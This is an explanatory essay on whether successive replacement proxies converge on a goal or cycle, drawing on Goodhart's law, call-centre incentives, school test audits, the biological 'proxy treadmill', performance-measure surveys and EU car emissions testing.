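# Do successive replacement proxies converge on the intended goal or cycle?

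## What it means for a sequence of proxies to converge, stall or cycle

A proxy is a measurable signal that people reward in place of a target, which is the thing they want but cannot easily measure. Schools want educated pupils but reward test scores, and universities want good research but count citations. Once people are rewarded for the proxy, its link with the target tends to weaken, and whoever relies on it usually looks for a replacement. Rewarding the replacement then puts its link with the target under the same pressure. Over a long run of replacements, the proxies might converge by getting ever closer to the target, stall part of the way there, or cycle back to where they started.

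### One call centre, three proxies

Suppose a call centre manager wants agents to solve callers' problems. Trust and reassurance can't be measured as precisely as the length of a call, and according to Call Centre Helper's *Do You Know the Hidden Cost of AHT?*, organisations drift towards whatever is easiest to count. So the manager pays agents for the number of calls they complete, using that number as a proxy for the target, solved problems. The agents are the optimiser, the party that pushes the proxy up. They find that a rushed call earns as much as a useful one, which lets them game the proxy by raising it without a matching rise in the target.

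The crudest version of this trick is to hang up on customers. Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, studied a year of calls to an Israeli bank's small call centre and found that 7% of calls with an agent lasted under ten seconds between January and October 1999. The centre's manager discovered that most of these calls were short because agents hung up to get extra rest. The share fell to 2% after the centre took corrective steps in October. These agents wanted rest rather than a bonus, so the case shows the trick but not the effect of a pay scheme. Brown and colleagues add, however, that such behaviour often comes from schemes that overemphasise short calls or the number of calls.

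Suppose the manager now pays for minutes of conversation instead. Agents no longer gain by hanging up, so they start to stretch easy calls. (Paying for *short* calls would have changed little, since an agent who keeps calls short also handles more of them.) The manager then switches to paying for customer ratings. Agents plead for five stars, hand out refunds the firm cannot afford, and pass angry callers to a colleague before the survey begins. A replacement round consists of adopting a proxy, optimising it, finding it gamed and replacing it.

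Gaming needs no intent to deceive, and the optimiser need not be a person. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) collects cases from economics, academia, machine learning and ecology. In the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), co-author Oliver Braganza explains that a large tail may at first have been a useful sign of a fit male, but because peahens preferred large tails, they grew until they became a burden.

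### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general observation is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original statement that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. "Target" here means the proxy people aim at, not the goal behind it. E. F. Lindquist, an early designer of standardised school tests, had already warned in 1951 that the continued use of a test would itself reduce the correlation between its scores and what it was meant to indicate.

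None of these statements explains *how* the link breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways:

- In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for whatever error the score contains, so the agent with the month's best ratings probably also had easy callers.
- In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the target no longer holds: going from five calls an hour to eight may mean more help, and going to forty does not.
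- In the causal variant, someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the target, as when a manager who has noticed that thorough help takes time imposes a minimum call length.
- In the adversarial variant, other people with aims of their own manipulate the proxy, like the agents who hang up.

How much a new proxy can repair depends on the variant of Goodhart's law. It can reduce the regressional variant but not eliminate it. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses a simple model in which the proxy $m$ equals the target $\theta$ plus independent noise $\varepsilon$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and target, a gain of $G$ in the proxy includes a real gain of $\rho^2 G$, and the remaining $(1-\rho^2)G$ is noise. With $\rho^2 = 0.8$, a ten-point gain on the proxy brings eight points on the target. More optimization doesn't change that proportion, but a less noisy proxy with $\rho^2 =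 0.95$ would bring nine and a half. The target never falls in this model, but it rises less than the proxy.

Whether optimising a proxy stays useful depends on how its error is distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports results in which optimisation stays useful when the target has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that extreme values of the target are more common than extreme errors. A very high score then still mostly reflects a high value of the target.

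A new proxy can repair an extremal failure within the range where someone has refitted it, until optimisation pushes into another unfamiliar range. It can fully repair a causal failure if the only practical way to raise the new proxy is to improve the target. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that causal failure also disappears without a new proxy when people only select cases that already score high and do nothing to raise the score. Repairs are least secure against adversarial failure, because a new proxy removes the known trick but leaves the agents free to look for another.

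Another option is to optimise less. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim regards regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid, but accepts that regressional failures are unavoidable when optimisation is unconstrained.

### The gap and four ways it can move

To tell whether replacement is working, we can track the gap over the rounds. The gap is the best attainable value of the target minus the target's value after the optimiser has optimised the current proxy. Neth calls this quantity "ideal proxy loss" in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

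His example has two good things, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and the target is their sum. Limited resources allow only combinations with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best of these has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, maximising it drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, which leaves a gap of roughly 2.4. Whether this is worse than *before* depends on the starting point. The total drops from 6 to 4.25 if there were three of each, but it rises from 4 to 4.25 if there were two of each, so a proxy can do some good and still leave a large gap.

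In the call centre example, suppose that agents could solve at most 90 problems in every 100 calls. The table gives invented figures for how far they fall short of 90. The first number in each cell is the shortfall in the first weeks of a new proxy, and the second is the gap, meaning the shortfall after agents have had time to optimise for that proxy.

| Outcome | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
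|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20 → 40 | 12 → 20 | 6 → 10 | 3 → 5 |
| Plateau | 20 → 40 | 12 → 25 | 11 → 21 | 10 → 20 |
| Cycle | 20 → 40 | 12 → 40 | 12 → 40 | 12 → 40 |
| Growing divergence | 20 → 40 | 12 → 45 | 14 → 52 | 16 → 61 |

If the sequence converges, the gap halves with each replacement and approaches zero. If it plateaus, the gap shrinks at first and then settles near 20. If it cycles, the gap shrinks after each replacement and then widens again. If it increasingly diverges, each new proxy leaves callers worse served than the last one did, once the agents have adapted to it.

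Converging, stalling and cycling describe what happens to the gap between the proxy and the goal, but the manager sees only the proxy. Suppose the average rating is 4.8 out of 5 month after month. That consistency doesn't show that the rating tracks the number of problems solved. The rating could hold steady because agents help people well, or because they have all learnt to beg for high ratings.

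In school testing, the same decision can make a measure steadier but less accurate. In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, Koretz (2015) explains that test makers keep questions similar from year to year partly to save money and partly because similarity reduces the noise in estimates of change. But this similarity also lets teachers work out what to drill. Over five years, New York's eighth-grade mathematics test included twelve questions on one percentages standard, and eleven of them took one of two forms. Koretz writes that the result is "more precise but often badly misleading estimates of achievement".

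### The optimist's argument

People do not pick a replacement at random. They pick it knowing what went wrong last time, and the expectation of convergence rests on that. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Each replacement is costlier to fake than the proxy before it.
2. Each replacement is more holistic, meaning that it covers more of what makes up the target.
3. Each replacement is harder to game, since its designers have seen the tricks that beat the last one.
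4. These properties accumulate from round to round.
5. Therefore the gap shrinks.

Braganza gives the second premise some support in the University of Bonn interview. He thinks combining proxies is almost always useful, particularly when they capture different aspects of the goal. He says that if a third aspect turns out to suffer, a proxy can be added for that too, though this adds complexity and costs money.

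The fourth premise may not hold when one proxy replaces another. When the manager switches from call counts to ratings, the new scheme loses the one thing the old scheme did capture, which was whether callers get through at all. An agent can now score well by taking only six calls a day and delighting those callers. Gains accumulate only if the new proxy keeps what the old one got right, which adding a proxy might ensure but replacing one does not.

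The gap between proxy and goal can shrink in every round without approaching zero. For example, a gap that goes 40, 30, 25, 22.5 and so on never gets below 20. Showing that the gap approaches zero takes a stronger assumption, such as that each round removes at least some fixed share of the gap that remains.

The reply, based on the "proxy treadmill" that McCoy and Haig described in 2020, is that the optimiser also adapts and games each replacement in turn. On this view, the gap between proxy and goal keeps reopening, and measurement takes more and more resources.

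### Audit measures

Optimists and their critics can both expect callers to get better service in the weeks after a proxy is replaced, because the old tricks have stopped working and nobody has found new ones. In the table, the early reading for round 2 is 12 in every row. Ratings then climb whether the agents are solving more problems or only collecting more stars, so a manager who sees only the ratings cannot tell the beginning of convergence from the early phase of a cycle.

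An audit measure, meaning a second reading of the target that carries no reward, can distinguish the two cases. People have little reason to game it. The manager might phone a hundred randomly chosen callers a week later, ask whether the problem has gone away, and keep the answers out of anybody's pay. In the first weeks, the audit result would still be 12 in both cases. Only after the agents have adapted would it be 20 in one case and 40 in the other, and telling convergence from a plateau takes another round or two.

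*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports an audit of this kind in a large, poor urban school district that used one commercial test until 1986 and then switched to another. Scores are in grade equivalents, where 4.3 is the typical score of a pupil three months into fourth grade. In third-grade mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in the last year of the old test, fell to 3.7 on the new one, and was back at 4.3 by 1990. The researchers then gave the old test, which no longer counted, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median was 3.83, although the official results alone would have suggested that the schools had recovered.

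Pupils might have made less effort on a test without consequences. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave some pupils a parallel form of the current test, also without consequences, and the results were within one academic month of the official ones. The schools' ethnic make-up also did not change enough on average to explain the drop. The fall from 4.25 to 3.83 still does not prove that pupils had learnt less, because preparation for the 1986 test may have partly raised that year's score. Reading scores followed a different pattern, falling from 3.8 to 3.0 with the switch and barely rising by 1990.

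Kentucky's programme of the early 1990s gives better evidence on whether a broader replacement test helps, because it relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, whereas both of the district's tests were multiple-choice. The state legislature had required the test to follow the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with lower stakes, so gains on the state test could be checked against federal scores. Koretz reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test within two years but did not rise at all on the federal one.

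An audit can mislead too. Scores on two tests may diverge without any gaming because the tests cover somewhat different material. Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, disputes that high stakes inflate scores. He blames lax test security, which he finds behind inflated scores on low-stakes tests as well. If he is right, removing the stakes does not by itself make scores trustworthy, and the questions must still be kept secret. Neth adds that the effects of optimising a proxy may arrive late, and that the target may fall for unrelated reasons. A bad month of call-backs could reflect gamed ratings or a faulty product. Comparing agents paid by ratings with a similar group on a flat wage would help distinguish the two, as long as the manager does not base bonuses on call-backs, which would turn the audit into the next proxy.

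## Why each replacement may be gamed in its turn

If the manager based bonuses on the call-backs, agents would soon try to influence the results, perhaps by asking callers to be kind when they are called back next week. On the treadmill view, every replacement is gamed too. This can happen only if people still need a proxy after the old one fails, and if each new proxy can be raised in some way that takes less effort than serving the target.

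The obstacles that made people use a proxy remain after they replace it. According to *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, people can't observe most goals directly, can't foresee every way of producing the signal they reward, and have to rank their options on a single scale to choose consistently. French officials in Hanoi in 1902 wanted fewer rats, but they could not run a continuous rat census, let alone work out how much each rat catcher had contributed to a decline, so they paid for dead rats. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, they paid for tails instead. Residents brought in thousands of tails while tailless rats ran about the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some people began to farm rats. The officials had switched to tails to get rid of the corpses rather than to stop cheating, but the switch made cheating easier because a rat can still breed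 without its tail.

John and colleagues point out that some actions raise only the proxy, some serve only the target and some do both. Rewarding the proxy is supposed to encourage actions that do both, but it equally rewards those that raise only the proxy, which often seem easier. Effort then moves towards these actions and away from useful work that nobody rewards. John and colleagues expect complex systems to contain more of these shortcuts, but they describe this as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

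### Blocking one exploit leaves its neighbour

If the manager keeps the proxy but forbids the trick, the optimiser chooses the remaining action with the highest proxy score. This is often a close variant of the forbidden one, with nearly the same score and nearly the same harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, named this pattern "nearest unblocked strategy".

If agents earn a bonus for each call, one who hangs up after five seconds can get through 720 calls an hour, ignoring the pauses between calls, while one who spends five minutes helping each caller gets through 12. If the manager stops counting calls under ten seconds, agents can hang up after eleven and still get through 327 an hour. If the minimum is a minute, they can hang up after 61 seconds and get through 59. Hanging up early stops earning a larger bonus only when the minimum gets close to five minutes, and by then the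 rule also penalises agents who solve simple problems quickly.

A ban stops the gaming if it covers the whole family of tricks, if the optimiser can't find the ones that remain, or if those now take so much effort that honest work is the next best option. The argument that each replacement may be gamed applies most directly to patches, which leave the ranking of all other actions unchanged. A new proxy reranks every action and might put honest work at the top.

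An agent that can no longer game the old proxy may find an equally useless way to satisfy the new one. John and colleagues retell an apocryphal story about a Soviet factory that was rewarded for the number of nails it made, so it made millions of flimsy ones. When the planners switched to weight, flimsy nails no longer earned rewards, and the factory made a single immense nail instead.

### The proxy treadmill

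*Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* (McCoy and Haig, 2020) describes what happens when both sides keep adapting. In one example, females of an imagined bird species judge males by the redness of their feathers, because producing the colour takes a well-functioning metabolism. At first, redness is informative, and both the choosy females and the healthy males benefit. Then some males evolve a feather structure that makes them look 25% redder without being any healthier. They win mates and their sons inherit the structure, so healthy males without it lose their advantage. Females can respond by demanding 25% more redness or by adding another test, such as how vigorously a male dances.

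Raising the standard can restore the information. While only some males have the new structure, a very red male may be healthy or may just have the structure. Once all of them have it, differences in redness again reflect health, and the higher standard sorts males as well as the old one did. McCoy and Haig suggest that something like this happened in dwarf mongooses, which leave scent marks whose height indicates body size. A male that does a handstand can mark higher than his size warrants. Once every male does handstands, the height of a mark indicates size again, but males now have to do handstands to provide the same information as before.

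John and colleagues, who include McCoy, list three hallmarks of the treadmill:

- Instability means that the arms race keeps the two sides from settling into a stable arrangement, because each response opens up new ways to raise the proxy.
- Escalation means more of the same signal, such as longer tails, higher test scores or more publications, with a rising standard to match.
- Elaboration means a change in kind, as when tails take on complex shapes or universities begin to look at applicants' extracurricular activities as well as their grades.

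Escalation alone need not widen the gap between the proxy and the target. If every agent's rating rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But equal rises are possible only while the scale has room at the top. Tails can grow longer and hormone levels can rise for a long time, but a five-star rating stops at five, and a manager whose agents all score 4.9 has to look for something else to measure.

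### Embryos and the hormone test

McCoy and Haig's most detailed case is pregnancy, which is easier to study than courtship because biologists understand the genes behind many of the hormones involved. At least 22% of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception. McCoy and Haig see these early losses partly as selection, since a mother who stops investing in a weak embryo early can put the resources into a healthier one later.

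A pregnancy continues only if the mother has enough progesterone, a hormone that keeps the lining of the womb in place. For the first weeks, this progesterone comes from the corpus luteum, which forms from the follicle that released the egg. The corpus luteum needs luteinizing hormone (LH) from the mother's pituitary gland, and the amount it needs rises quickly after ovulation. If it gets too little, menstruation begins about two weeks after ovulation and ends the pregnancy. By the seventh week, the placenta makes enough progesterone to sustain the pregnancy without the corpus luteum.

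The early embryos of monkeys, apes and humans make their own version of LH, called chorionic gonadotropin (CG). The corpus luteum responds to CG as it does to LH, so an embryo can keep a pregnancy going even if the mother's LH falls. McCoy and Haig conjecture that CG began as a simple form of cheating, and compare it to a student forging an A+ on a report card.

In their account, mothers then evolved to require much more of the hormone. An embryo needs working cellular machinery to build the protein in CG and attach sugars to it, and healthy embryos made more. The higher requirement therefore turned a forged signal into a fairly reliable test of an embryo's health.

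Embryos then evolved ways of passing the test without being healthier. A hormone's level in the blood depends on its production rate multiplied by how long each molecule lasts, and both increased. Gene duplication raised production. A single set of human chromosomes carries six copies of the gene for CG's distinctive part, compared with three in rhesus macaques. An extra segment at the end of the molecule made it last longer. LH has a half-life of 21 to 25 minutes, while estimates for human CG range from 11 to 462 hours. Mothers' requirements rose again in response, and embryos now have to produce very large amounts of CG to survive.

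Biologists have measured the gene copies and half-lives, but the sequence of moves and countermoves is a reconstruction. Comparisons between species support this reconstruction. Mammals whose embryos do not make CG show no such steep rise in the LH a pregnancy needs, and horses evolved a long-lasting CG independently of primates. McCoy and Haig also predict that the mother's hormone receptors should have evolved unusually fast where CG binds, which biologists can test. Their evidence supports escalation and elaboration far better than a lasting gap, because they have no measure of how well mothers sorted embryos before CG appeared or how well they do so now.

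### Why worn-out proxies linger

The females in the feather example add dancing to redness rather than replacing it. McCoy and Haig call a trait "aesthetic residue" when it no longer indicates quality but choosers still demand it.

The biologist Ronald Fisher explained why choosers might get stuck with such a trait. A female who stops caring about redness may have dull-colored sons, who will struggle to find mates as long as other females still prefer red males. The first females to drop the preference are therefore worse off, even if every female would be better off if all of them dropped it.

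McCoy and Haig compare this to what happened at Princeton University, which began to hold down its grades in 2004 while averages elsewhere kept rising. No peer institution followed. Critics argued that low grades could hurt students applying for jobs, and some applicants chose other universities. Princeton dropped the policy in 2014. Employers might have learned more about students from lower grades if every university had given them, but when only one did, its students were at a disadvantage.

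A proxy can also persist because a better one costs too much, as John and colleagues note. Suppose that phoning callers a week later would help the manager choose which agents to train, saving the firm £2,000 a month. If the calls cost £3,000 a month, it makes sense to keep the flawed ratings. The replacements then stop short of the intended goal, even though nobody has made a mistake. Sometimes nothing forces a change, because the people who rely on the proxy do not suffer when it misleads them.

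An old proxy can still be worth keeping. A minimum number of calls would have stopped agents on the ratings scheme from taking only six a day, even if every agent met it easily and it didn't help identify the best ones. McCoy and Haig leave open whether successful tests keep their value by eliminating the worst candidates or by distinguishing among the best. If it is by eliminating the worst, a proxy that no longer identifies the best can remain useful as a minimum standard. But both sides have to keep putting effort into it. In McCoy and Haig's example, automated Twitter accounts must keep up every old sign of being human to avoid detection, while the detection software has to check the old signs as well as the new ones.

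### The performance paradox

In 1994 Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta used the term "performance paradox" for a pattern in which organisations keep adding performance measures that correlate only weakly with their existing ones.

In his chapter *The running down of performance measures*, Meyer argues that people change their behaviour in response to a measure, which makes it worse at separating good performance from bad. He calls this the "use-it-and-lose-it" principle in *Finding performance*, a chapter in a 2002 collection on business performance measurement. With use, scores bunch together, sometimes quickly. If fifty branches all score 95%, a manager can't use the measure to tell which ones need help.

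Scores can bunch together without gaming, though. If all fifty branches have learnt to serve their customers well, the measure no longer distinguishes them because the gap between them has shrunk. *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (Meyer, 2002) discusses running down using, among other records, emergency shutdowns at the best and worst nuclear plants. If the worst plants came to have as few shutdowns as the best, they may simply have become safer.

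When a measure has stopped being useful, a manager gains little from a new one that ranks the branches the same way. The new measure has to pick up differences the old one misses, so the two will tend to correlate weakly. This makes the new measure informative but also raises doubt about what the two are measuring. If two measures correlate with the same target at $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and their errors are independent, they correlate with each other at $\rho_1\rho_2$. Two good measures at 0.9 each would correlate at 0.81. If they correlate at only 0.1, they can't both be good measures of the same target, and if they were equally good, each would correlate with it at only about 0.32. They may still be useful if they capture separate parts of the target. The correlation may also be low just because the old measure no longer varies much.

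John and colleagues describe a case from earlier research in which a large bank adopted a replacement of this kind. It gave branch managers incentives to increase customer satisfaction, and was soon rewarding some of its least profitable branches. Adding more measures causes further problems when pay depends on all of them. Meyer observes in *Finding performance* that people will game a formula that combines the measures, but if a manager combines them by judgement, staff cannot see how their results affect their pay. He found that firms with 50 to 60 top-level measures were common, and the longest list he had seen contained 117.

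His most direct evidence on whether replacing measures helps comes from surveys of American companies by the Institute of Management Accountants. The institute asked people, mostly accountants and controllers, whether they had been involved in changing their company's performance measures and how well the measures supported management's objectives.

| Year | Had been involved in changing the measures | Rated them "less than adequate" or "poor" |
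|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 35% | 35% |
| 1993 | 56% | 43% |
| 1995 | 64% | 38% |
| 1996 | 63% | 43% |

According to *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, 34% of accountants were dissatisfied in 1997, 40% in 2000 and 33% in 2001. Their companies changed measures rapidly for years, but about the same share of accountants were dissatisfied at the end as at the beginning.

This is only weak evidence of a treadmill. The 1992 survey covered 350 large companies and the 1996 survey about 1,300 of all sizes, so they sampled different mixes of firms. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to the gap, because people may come to expect more as measurement improves. Neely and Austin, writing in the same collection as Meyer, cite a 1999 study of the balanced scorecard, which combines financial measures with measures of customers, internal processes and learning. Companies that had fully adopted it said it was better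 than their previous system but still barely adequate. Neely and Austin attribute much of this to the pace of change in business. If a firm changes its strategy every few months, last year's measures go out of date even if nobody games them.

Meyer gives another explanation that does not depend on gaming. He defines a firm's economic performance as the cash it has yet to earn, which nobody can measure today. Every available measure is therefore "second best", and replacing one with another cannot completely close the gap between measure and performance. Some measures are still good enough to rely on, such as a charity's fundraising thermometer, which predicts the final total well as long as this year's campaign resembles earlier ones.

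Meyer and Gupta concluded from the paradox that organisations keep control partly because they do not know exactly what performance is. A possible explanation is that a measure is most useful before people have adapted to it, so a firm that keeps changing its measures gets some undistorted information from each. If so, constant replacement can be worthwhile even if the measures never get closer to the target.

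### Signals that return and signals that pile up

The gap between the proxy and the goal can cycle even if no proxy is used twice. A manager who went from call counts to minutes to ratings and back to call counts would also be cycling through the proxies, while one who kept all three and added a fourth would be elaborating.

Most of the evidence for the treadmill shows elaboration, but McCoy and Haig describe one case in which a single signal keeps gaining and losing its value. Sea lamprey larvae release a chemical that guides migrating adults. Males began to produce it too, which deceived females into approaching them. Females then began to use it to judge a male's size and condition, which made it informative. Males then evolved to make vastly more of it, and small males grew disproportionately large livers, the organ that produces it. Females evolved to tell the larval and male signals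 apart.

In a 1995 model by Yoh Iwasa and Andrew Pomiankowski, mate preferences can keep changing because ornaments and preferences quickly affect each other, while the disadvantage of being choosy acts slowly.

In a simplified version, let $t$ be the average size of the males' ornament, measured from the size best for survival, and let $p$ be the strength of the females' preference for large ornaments, negative if they prefer small ones. Selection pushes $t$ in the direction of $ap - ct^3$, where $ap$ is the advantage in attracting mates and $ct^3$ is the harm to survival. Offspring tend to inherit the ornament and the preference together, so a change in $t$ pulls $p$ the same way. Being choosy also takes time and energy, which slowly pushes $p$ back towards zero.

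A population starts with a small preference for large ornaments. The survival cost is negligible near $t = 0$, so ornaments grow, which strengthens the preference and makes the ornaments grow further. This runaway ends when the survival cost matches the mating advantage. The cost of choosiness then gradually weakens the preference, and the ornaments shrink with it. Below a certain size, the survival cost is too small to restrain the feedback, which now drives the population down past zero to a preference for *small* ornaments. The same process then runs in reverse, so the original preference eventually returns.

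In this model no one cheats, and the ornament doesn't have to indicate anything about the male. Preferences can therefore cycle without gaming, so a measure that falls out of favour and returns is not by itself evidence of a treadmill. John and colleagues treat this kind of runaway as one possible instance of the treadmill, which in its minimal form requires only a conflict of interest between choosy females and low-quality males.

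### What can hold the treadmill back

John and colleagues argue that rewarding a proxy creates a pressure towards failure, but they don't think proxies must keep failing, because other forces push the other way. One is selection on whoever uses the proxy. A female who chooses a mate by deceptive signals has weaker offspring, so over time selection should favour females who rely on signals that are harder to fake. Some signals are also directly caused by the quality that matters, which may make them impossible to inflate.

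Competition can do the same for companies. Suppose a sales department rewards its staff for the number of calls they make, and they rush through calls that might have led to a sale. Revenue falls, and senior managers put pressure on the department, which gives it a reason to find a better measure. If nobody fixes the problem, the firm may go bankrupt. The Soviet nail factory had no customers who could refuse its nails. John and colleagues therefore expect the worst and most persistent failures in institutions where people who choose a bad proxy face few consequences. But competition only corrects failures that reduce profit, and profit is itself a proxy for what society wants, so a firm with excellent internal measures can still do harm, for example by polluting a river.

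Their best counterexample is the regulation of medicines. Over the twentieth century, drug companies repeatedly found ways around the rules and regulators responded with new ones, as the treadmill view predicts. Yet medicines became far safer than they were when people sold arsenic as a universal cure. The example shows that an arms race over the rules can go on for decades while the target improves. It does not show how much the rules achieved, because better chemistry and medical knowledge probably account for some of the improvement.

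One commentary published alongside the article objected that costly signals can remain reliable indefinitely in earlier evolutionary models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are liable to a treadmill. Another argued that academia is in a worse state than the article describes, with outsiders exploiting researchers' need for publications and some proxies replacing the goal itself.

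Part of the dispute over reliable signals is about timing. Equilibrium models describe where a system settles once both sides have finished adapting, and a signal that survives to that point may well be reliable. John and colleagues doubt that many systems reach that point, because new tricks may arrive before the old ones have been dealt with. McCoy and Haig accept that honest assessment is possible as long as the examiner keeps ahead of new tricks. How badly a proxy fails therefore depends on how quickly its users can respond compared with the people or organisms they are judging.

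## Making the signal costlier to fake

People who can't keep up with new tricks might instead look for a proxy that is hard to fake, which is the optimist's first premise. Economists and biologists separately worked out when this succeeds. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence modelled how employers could use a qualification to identify able people even if the courses teach nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn. Two years later, the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that a peacock's tail is a handicap that only a healthy male can survive. Many biologists doubted him until Alan Grafen showed mathematically in 1990 that such signals can stay reliable if they burden weak males more than strong ones.

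### When a signal separates good from bad

Suppose the call centre manager wants to promote agents who understand the firm's products, and a promotion is worth 10 to an agent. The manager asks applicants for a certificate. An agent who knows the products can pass the exam after a weekend's revision, at a cost of 4, but one who doesn't must memorise hundreds of answers, at a cost of 12. Taking the exam leaves the knowledgeable agent 6 better off and the other 2 worse off, so only knowledgeable agents take it. If $R$ is the reward, $h$ the cost of sending the signal honestly and $f$ the cost of faking it, the signal separates the two groups when $h < R < f$.

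Now an app that gives answers through an earpiece cuts the cost to 3 for everybody. Both kinds of agent gain 7 by taking the exam, so the manager can't use the certificate to tell them apart. Asking for two certificates raises the cost to 6, but both still gain 4. Asking for four raises it to 12, and nobody applies. No number of certificates will work, because the cost is the same for both kinds of agent, so any number that deters one also deters the other.

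Raising the standard helps if, even with the app, a certificate costs an ignorant agent more than a knowledgeable one. If a certificate now costs a knowledgeable agent 1 and an ignorant one 3, requiring four certificates raises the costs to 4 and 12, which restores the original situation. More generally, the number of certificates has to lie between $R/f$ and $R/h$, which is possible only if $h$ is smaller than $f$. This is why escalation on the proxy treadmill sometimes restores a signal and sometimes only wastes effort.

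A signal can also fail because the reward for faking it grows, even if nobody finds a new way to fake it. If the promotion becomes worth 15, memorising the answers is worthwhile even at a cost of 12. The stakes may rise as more people rely on a proxy that works well, so its users may have to keep raising the standard just to keep it informative.

Separation helps the manager choose between agents, but it doesn't by itself lead anyone to learn the products. More callers get help only if the manager then puts the knowledgeable agents where they are needed.

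### Signals that the target produces

Some signals take almost no effort to send honestly and are impossible to fake, because the quality they indicate produces them. Biologists call these index signals. For example, a tiger scratches a tree as high as it can reach, so the height of the mark indicates the tiger's size, and a small tiger can't leave a higher mark by trying harder. In a call centre, an example might be a broadband line that was dead before a call and works afterwards. An agent can plead with the customer for a good rating, but pleading won't repair the line.

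An index is reliable only as long as nothing except the target can change it. The height of a dwarf mongoose's scent mark fails as an index of body size because the mongoose can also raise the mark by doing a handstand.

Feather colour seemed hard to fake for similar reasons. Birds can't make carotenoids, the pigments behind many red and yellow feathers, so they have to get them from food. Biologists disagree about why a bright male should be healthy. Some regard the colour as a costly signal, because a sick bird needs the pigments for other purposes. Others regard it as an index, because turning yellow pigments red may depend on the same cell machinery that keeps the bird alive.

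Some real birds closely resemble the imaginary ones that look redder without being healthier. In 2021 Dakota McCoy and other biologists compared male and female *Ramphocelus* tanagers, songbirds of Central and South America. The males are far more vivid, but both sexes have similar carotenoid pigments in their feathers. Much of the difference comes from broad, angled structures in the males' feathers that make the same pigment look more intense.

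The pigment is as hard to obtain as ever, but females respond to colour, which feather shape can also produce. How hard a signal is to fake therefore depends on the easiest way to produce it, which may not be the one its users had in mind. It is unknown whether female tanagers now choose worse mates. McCoy's team compared males with females rather than healthy males with sick ones, and if every male has the same feather structures, differences in colour among males may still reflect pigment.

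### Car emissions from the laboratory to the road

European regulators have repeatedly tried to make a test harder to beat, and they have data on the results. The European Union adopted CO2 standards for new cars in 2009. The goal is lower emissions on the road, and the proxy is an official value from a laboratory test. Carmakers, the optimisers, must keep the average official value of the cars they sell under a limit.

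The original test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), took 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres with gentle acceleration. A carmaker could lower its cars' measured CO2 emissions by making them more efficient in everyday driving or by preparing them specifically for the test. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report from the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared official values with the fuel consumption that German drivers logged on the website Spritmonitor.de. Cars from 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than in the test, and cars from 2016 emitted about 37% more.

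A new test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), began to replace the NEDC in September 2017. It is longer and faster, and the European Commission says it is meant to represent real driving better. For 2018 cars, the discrepancy between official and real-world emissions was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. The new test brought official values closer to real-world emissions without making any car burn less fuel, so its benefit depended on how carmakers responded.

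In the same year, regulators began to test new models on public roads, with portable analysers attached to the exhaust. Volkswagen had been caught in 2015 using software that recognised the laboratory test and cut nitrogen oxides only during it. To pass a road test, such software would have to clean the exhaust during almost any normal drive, which is nearly what the regulators want. Cheating would then cost a carmaker almost as much as complying. The road-test limits apply to nitrogen oxides and particles, but the official CO2 value still comes from the laboratory.

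Since 2021, new cars have also carried meters that record how much fuel or electricity they use and how far they travel, according to the European Environment Agency. These readings are close to an index signal for CO2. For each litre of fuel a car uses per 100 kilometres, it emits 22.78 grams of CO2 per kilometre if it runs on petrol and 26.31 if it runs on diesel, whatever the carmaker does. The readings do not yet affect carmakers' targets, so they also work as an audit measure.

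The table shows how far real-world emissions exceeded official values in cars without a plug, as Díaz and colleagues report them.

| Year of first registration | Test | Drivers' logs, Germany | Fuel meters, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | 4% | – |
| 2016 | NEDC | about 37% | – |
| 2018 | NEDC | 30% | – |
| 2018 | WLTP | about 8% | – |
| 2021 | WLTP | about 11% | 18% |
| 2022 | WLTP | 11–12% | 18% |
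| 2023 | WLTP | about 12% | 19% |
| 2024 | WLTP | little changed | not yet published |

The new test cut the discrepancy for these cars by 22 percentage points in 2018, and by 2023 it had grown again by about four points. That is less than one point a year, compared with more than two a year between 2001 and 2016. An earlier report, ICCT (2024), used the same website and found a higher discrepancy, 14.1% for 2022. The newer report uses different conversion factors and different rules for excluding implausible readings, which may explain its lower figure.

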